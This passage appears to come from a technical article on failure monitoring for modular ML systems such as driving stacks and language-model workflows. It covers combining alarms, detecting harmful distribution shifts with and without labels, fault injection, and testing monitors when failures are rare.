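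The engineers may be able to use both alarms instead of choosing one. If the upstream alarm made the robot slow down, an emergency stop might take only 0.4 seconds. The downstream alarm would then come in time to prevent the 30 collisions in which both alarms go off. The robot would slow down in 1,000 runs but make an emergency stop in only 50 of them, which is worthwhile if slowing down causes little disruption.

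Lead times vary, and an average can hide this. An alarm that comes 5.5 seconds before half the collisions and 0.5 seconds before the other half has an average lead time of 3 seconds, but it is too late half the time. A better measure is the share of all failures for which the alarm comes early enough to act.

A monitor can also combine the signals into one probability instead of using an "either" or "both" rule. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) start from a proof that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, such as sensor noise staying within a limit. They build a calibrated monitor for each assumption and combine the monitors' outputs, for example by multiplying them. In tests with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual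 ones.

As with an agent's steps, multiplying the confidences in the assumptions is inaccurate if the assumptions tend to fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues also introduce a calibration measure that penalises only overstated confidence in safety, reasoning that missed alarms are unsafe but false alarms are not. This suits a system with a harmless fallback, but it suits a car on a motorway less well because an unnecessary stop there can cause a crash.

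### Can a downstream signal reveal more than an upstream one?

A downstream module can't contain more information about the input than the data that reach it. This seems to be a reason to monitor upstream, before anything gets lost. The theorem behind the objection is the *data-processing inequality*. Let F be the outcome of the run (failure or success), U everything that the upstream module passes on, and D the downstream module's output. If the downstream module computes D from U alone, and any randomness it adds has no bearing on the outcome, then

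I(F; D) ≤ I(F; U)

Here I is mutual information, as in UProp's formula. D adds no information about F beyond what U contains, so U and D together contain exactly as much information about F as U alone. Together they also contain at least as much as D alone, so U contains at least as much information about F as D does.

The inequality is correct, but it compares all the information in U with all the information in D. A novelty score is a single number calculated from U, so by the same inequality it can contain much less information than U, or none.

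Suppose an upstream module outputs which of two lanes an obstacle is in and which lane the route requires. All four combinations are equally common in training, and the car fails when the obstacle is in the required lane. A novelty score is the same for every combination, so its AUROC for failure is 0.5. A downstream check on whether the planned path meets the obstacle has an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained on failures could do just as well upstream, because the module's output includes both lanes, but it would have to learn to compare them, which the planner does anyway.

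*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) states a related limit for classifiers. When only the mix of inputs changes, the loss of accuracy depends entirely on how much more often inputs land in the region where the model makes mistakes. A score that compares features without using outcomes also responds to changes outside that region, so it can't track the loss of accuracy perfectly. A probe trained on failures learns at least roughly where the mistakes are, which fits the near-tie between the early and late monitors of UniAD.

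The inequality's condition also often fails. A planner also receives the car's speed and route, DeepSORT uses the image as well as the detector's boxes, and an agent stores notes from earlier steps. These extra inputs can help determine the outcome, so the downstream output may be more informative about it than anything the upstream module passed on. Giving the upstream monitor the same inputs and history would restore its advantage in principle, but it would then be monitoring much more than one module.

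A monitor that sees only a module's inputs can't tell which runs fail because of randomness, even if it sees every input. For example, a language model that samples its words can read the same passage twice and answer correctly only once. The monitor has to see the answers to tell these two runs apart.

The objection is strongest when a module discards the evidence of its own mistake, as with words missing from a transcript or objects missing from a planner's output. In these cases, engineers should monitor the last point where the evidence still exists.

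### Telling harmful shifts from benign ones

The simplest remedy for false alarms on benign shifts is to judge monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues do. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, does the same. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 settings and found that ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by out-of-distribution images caught. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any vector that falls outside boxes drawn around the training vectors, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of out-of-distribution images.

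They also improved that method by building the boxes without the training pictures that the network had misclassified. These pictures tended to lie far from the rest of their class and stretched the boxes. Without them, the method caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost the same precision. The gain is small, but engineers could easily apply the idea to a larger system by fitting a novelty score only to successful runs.

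Those monitors judge one input at a time. Engineers also need to know whether a deployed system fails more often than it used to. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for this. It computes an upper bound on the failure rate under familiar conditions and, as results come in, a lower bound on the rate in use. It raises an alarm when

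lower bound in use > upper bound before deployment + tolerance

Suppose the failure rate before deployment was at most 3% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The alarm then goes off once the data show that the failure rate in use is above 5%. A shift that does not push the rate above 5% counts as benign, even if the inputs look very unusual.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because the engineers will keep checking it. If an ordinary test has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check, ten independent checks have a 65% chance of producing at least one. Repeated checks on accumulating data are not independent, but in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test still quickly exceeded its 10% limit, while the rate with their bound stayed within it.

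They tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of three distortions, only shifting the digit to one side was consistently harmful, although it seems the mildest to the eye. For a second network, which classified photographs and returned a set of possible labels, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

The test works for any bounded measure of loss, so the loss can measure failure of the whole chain of modules. But the test needs true outcomes, even if they arrive late. Warehouse staff soon know whether a robot dropped a box, but hospital staff may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right.

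*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the outcomes with a second model that estimates the first model's error. The method uses labelled data to choose a limit on the estimate that separates high errors from low ones, then counts how often the estimate exceeds that limit in deployment. The estimate can be quite poor as long as it is usually higher for high errors than for low ones. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

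Amoukou and colleagues point out that any number correlated with error could replace the second model, so a module signal that has passed the eight steps is a candidate. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that harmless inputs don't exceed the limit more often in use than in calibration. A novelty score would break this assumption the first time the car drives well in snow, because the snow would push the score over the limit even though the inputs are harmless.

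Other methods without labels use disagreement. One is D3M, introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025). It samples many alternative versions of a network's final layer, all compatible with the training data. For each batch of inputs, it records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the deployed network, and it raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with familiar batches. It would miss a mistake that all the versions share.

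*When to Trust a PFN* describes CALD, a method for models that classify rows of a table. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to make predictions on a new batch that differ from its original ones, while still classifying a few familiar, labelled examples correctly. These two goals conflict less when the batch is badly shifted than when it is familiar, so an unusually small error on the familiar examples suggests a bad shift.

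The paper tested CALD and 15 other scores on seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones, which lowered accuracy by less than 4.8 percentage points or even raised it. These are averages of the published rates, with every method set to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data:

| Method | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| Statistical test for any change (MMD) | 94% | 17% |
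| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The test for any change catches nearly every harmful shift because it raises an alarm for nearly every shift. CALD does better, but it still gave a false alarm every time on two of the benign shifts. Its lead over the model's plain confidence is also modest, especially since the researchers used known shifts to choose one of CALD's settings. With another model, TabPFN, CALD's averages fell to 77% and 47%.

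A few true outcomes can remove the need for assumptions about the estimated ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model judge a large number of outputs and use a small labelled sample to correct its bias:

estimated failure rate = judged rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − judged rate) on labelled cases

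Suppose the judge marks 8% of the unlabelled answers as wrong. It marks 9% of the labelled answers as wrong, but people mark 12% of them as wrong. The estimate is then 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. A bad judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

In a test on a question-answering model, each time step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method, which uses a judge as well as labels, raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for labels alone. In an image test, the new method raised its alarm about 160 steps after the error rate passed the permitted level, compared with about 200 for labels alone, and a method without labels raised no alarm. The judge therefore shortened the delay, but most of it remained, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

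*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a test by Prinster and colleagues (2025) that adapts to mild shifts and flags harmful ones. The test also distinguishes extreme changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

All these tests of failure rates need many cases to detect a change, so they can't prevent the robot's next collision. They belong in the eighth step, where a sustained rise in the failure rate is a reason to test the monitors again, even if no one has changed a module.

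### Corrupting one module at a time

Logged runs show which signals accompany failure, but not which module's errors cause it. Engineers can test the cause directly with *fault injection*: they corrupt one module's output, change nothing else, and compare the outcome with that of an unaltered run.

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, introduced faults into individual steps of language-model workflows, in which steps pass their output to other steps. They altered a step's instructions, removed part of its context or replaced its output, then measured the average change in the accuracy of the final result. They kept random sampling to a minimum so that chance differences wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the fault. Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first step. Later steps often repaired faults in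 the middle. Steps that combined many inputs were also more sensitive.

Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then those with many inputs, as far as the budget allows. The result for the last step is partly built in, because replacing the final answer with a wrong one leaves nothing to repair it. Sensitivity also says nothing about how often a step goes wrong. An estimate of a module's contribution to system risk needs both:

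contribution = P(fault in the module) × P(system failure | fault)

If a retriever goes wrong in 10% of runs and 30% of those runs fail, it contributes 3 percentage points to the system's failure rate. A final step that goes wrong in 1% of runs and always causes failure contributes 1 point, even though its errors are more than three times as likely to end in failure.

To choose which module to monitor, engineers should also record every module's signals during the runs with injected faults. For example, a detector fault might cause collisions and make the planner switch back and forth between paths without raising the detector's own uncertainty. Engineers would then monitor the planner, even though the detector is the module that needs repair.

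The test should also include faults that do no harm. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) corrupted single stages of retrieval systems, for example by adding a wrong year to a search query or pushing the relevant passage below the cut-off. According to the paper, the system may absorb the effects of such faults. The final test set of 480 runs favours those in which judges confirmed a fault at the corrupted stage, which suits the paper's aim of locating faults. For testing a failure monitor, absorbed faults are just as valuable, because they show whether it raises false alarms.

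Fault injection needs controls. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, inserts errors with minimal edits and includes a version that changes only the style of the text and one that restores the original after a fault. If the style change alone caused failures, the inserted error would not be the explanation. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses differential testing for the same purpose, to attribute safety violations to camera and lidar faults.

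*SSCBench* (2026) points out that after an error is injected into a run, the agent may receive correct information that contradicts it, receive that information too late, or never receive it. An agent that fails despite the correction has a different weakness from one that never had the chance to notice the error. Engineers therefore need to log what the agent saw after the error was injected, as well as whether it succeeded.

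### When failures are too rare to test a monitor

A good system may fail so rarely that its logs contain too few failures to test a monitor. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of failures, engineers need 29 failures, and the monitor has to catch all of them. A monitor that catches only 90% of failures would do that with a probability of 0.9²⁹, just under 5%. If one run in 100,000 fails, collecting 29 failures takes about 2.9 million runs.

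One substitute is to cause failures in simulation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half, they corrupted the information passed from perception to control. Missed vehicles, blind regions, invented vehicles, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision.

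Near misses are another substitute for crashes. Nascimento and colleagues also recorded the smallest distance between the car and any other vehicle, which is useful in every run, not just the few that end in a crash. A gradual error in position reduced this distance but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. The error may have used up a safety margin that would matter in a harder situation, or it may have been harmless, and we can't tell which from the distance alone. A monitor that predicts near misses well therefore may not predict crashes.

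Successful runs are plentiful, so engineers can still measure the false-alarm rate on real data. They can also run more of the dangerous situations, as long as they weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use. Without this weighting, the precision will look far too high, because it depends on how common failures are.

Even after these tests, the monitor's recall on real failures remains unproved. Injected faults include only those engineers thought of, and the simulated planner, sensors and other drivers may react differently from real ones. A monitor that catches every injected fault could still miss a new kind of real failure. Until there are enough real failures to measure recall, the alarm is best used in addition to safeguards that don't depend on it, such as a lower speed or a separate emergency brake.
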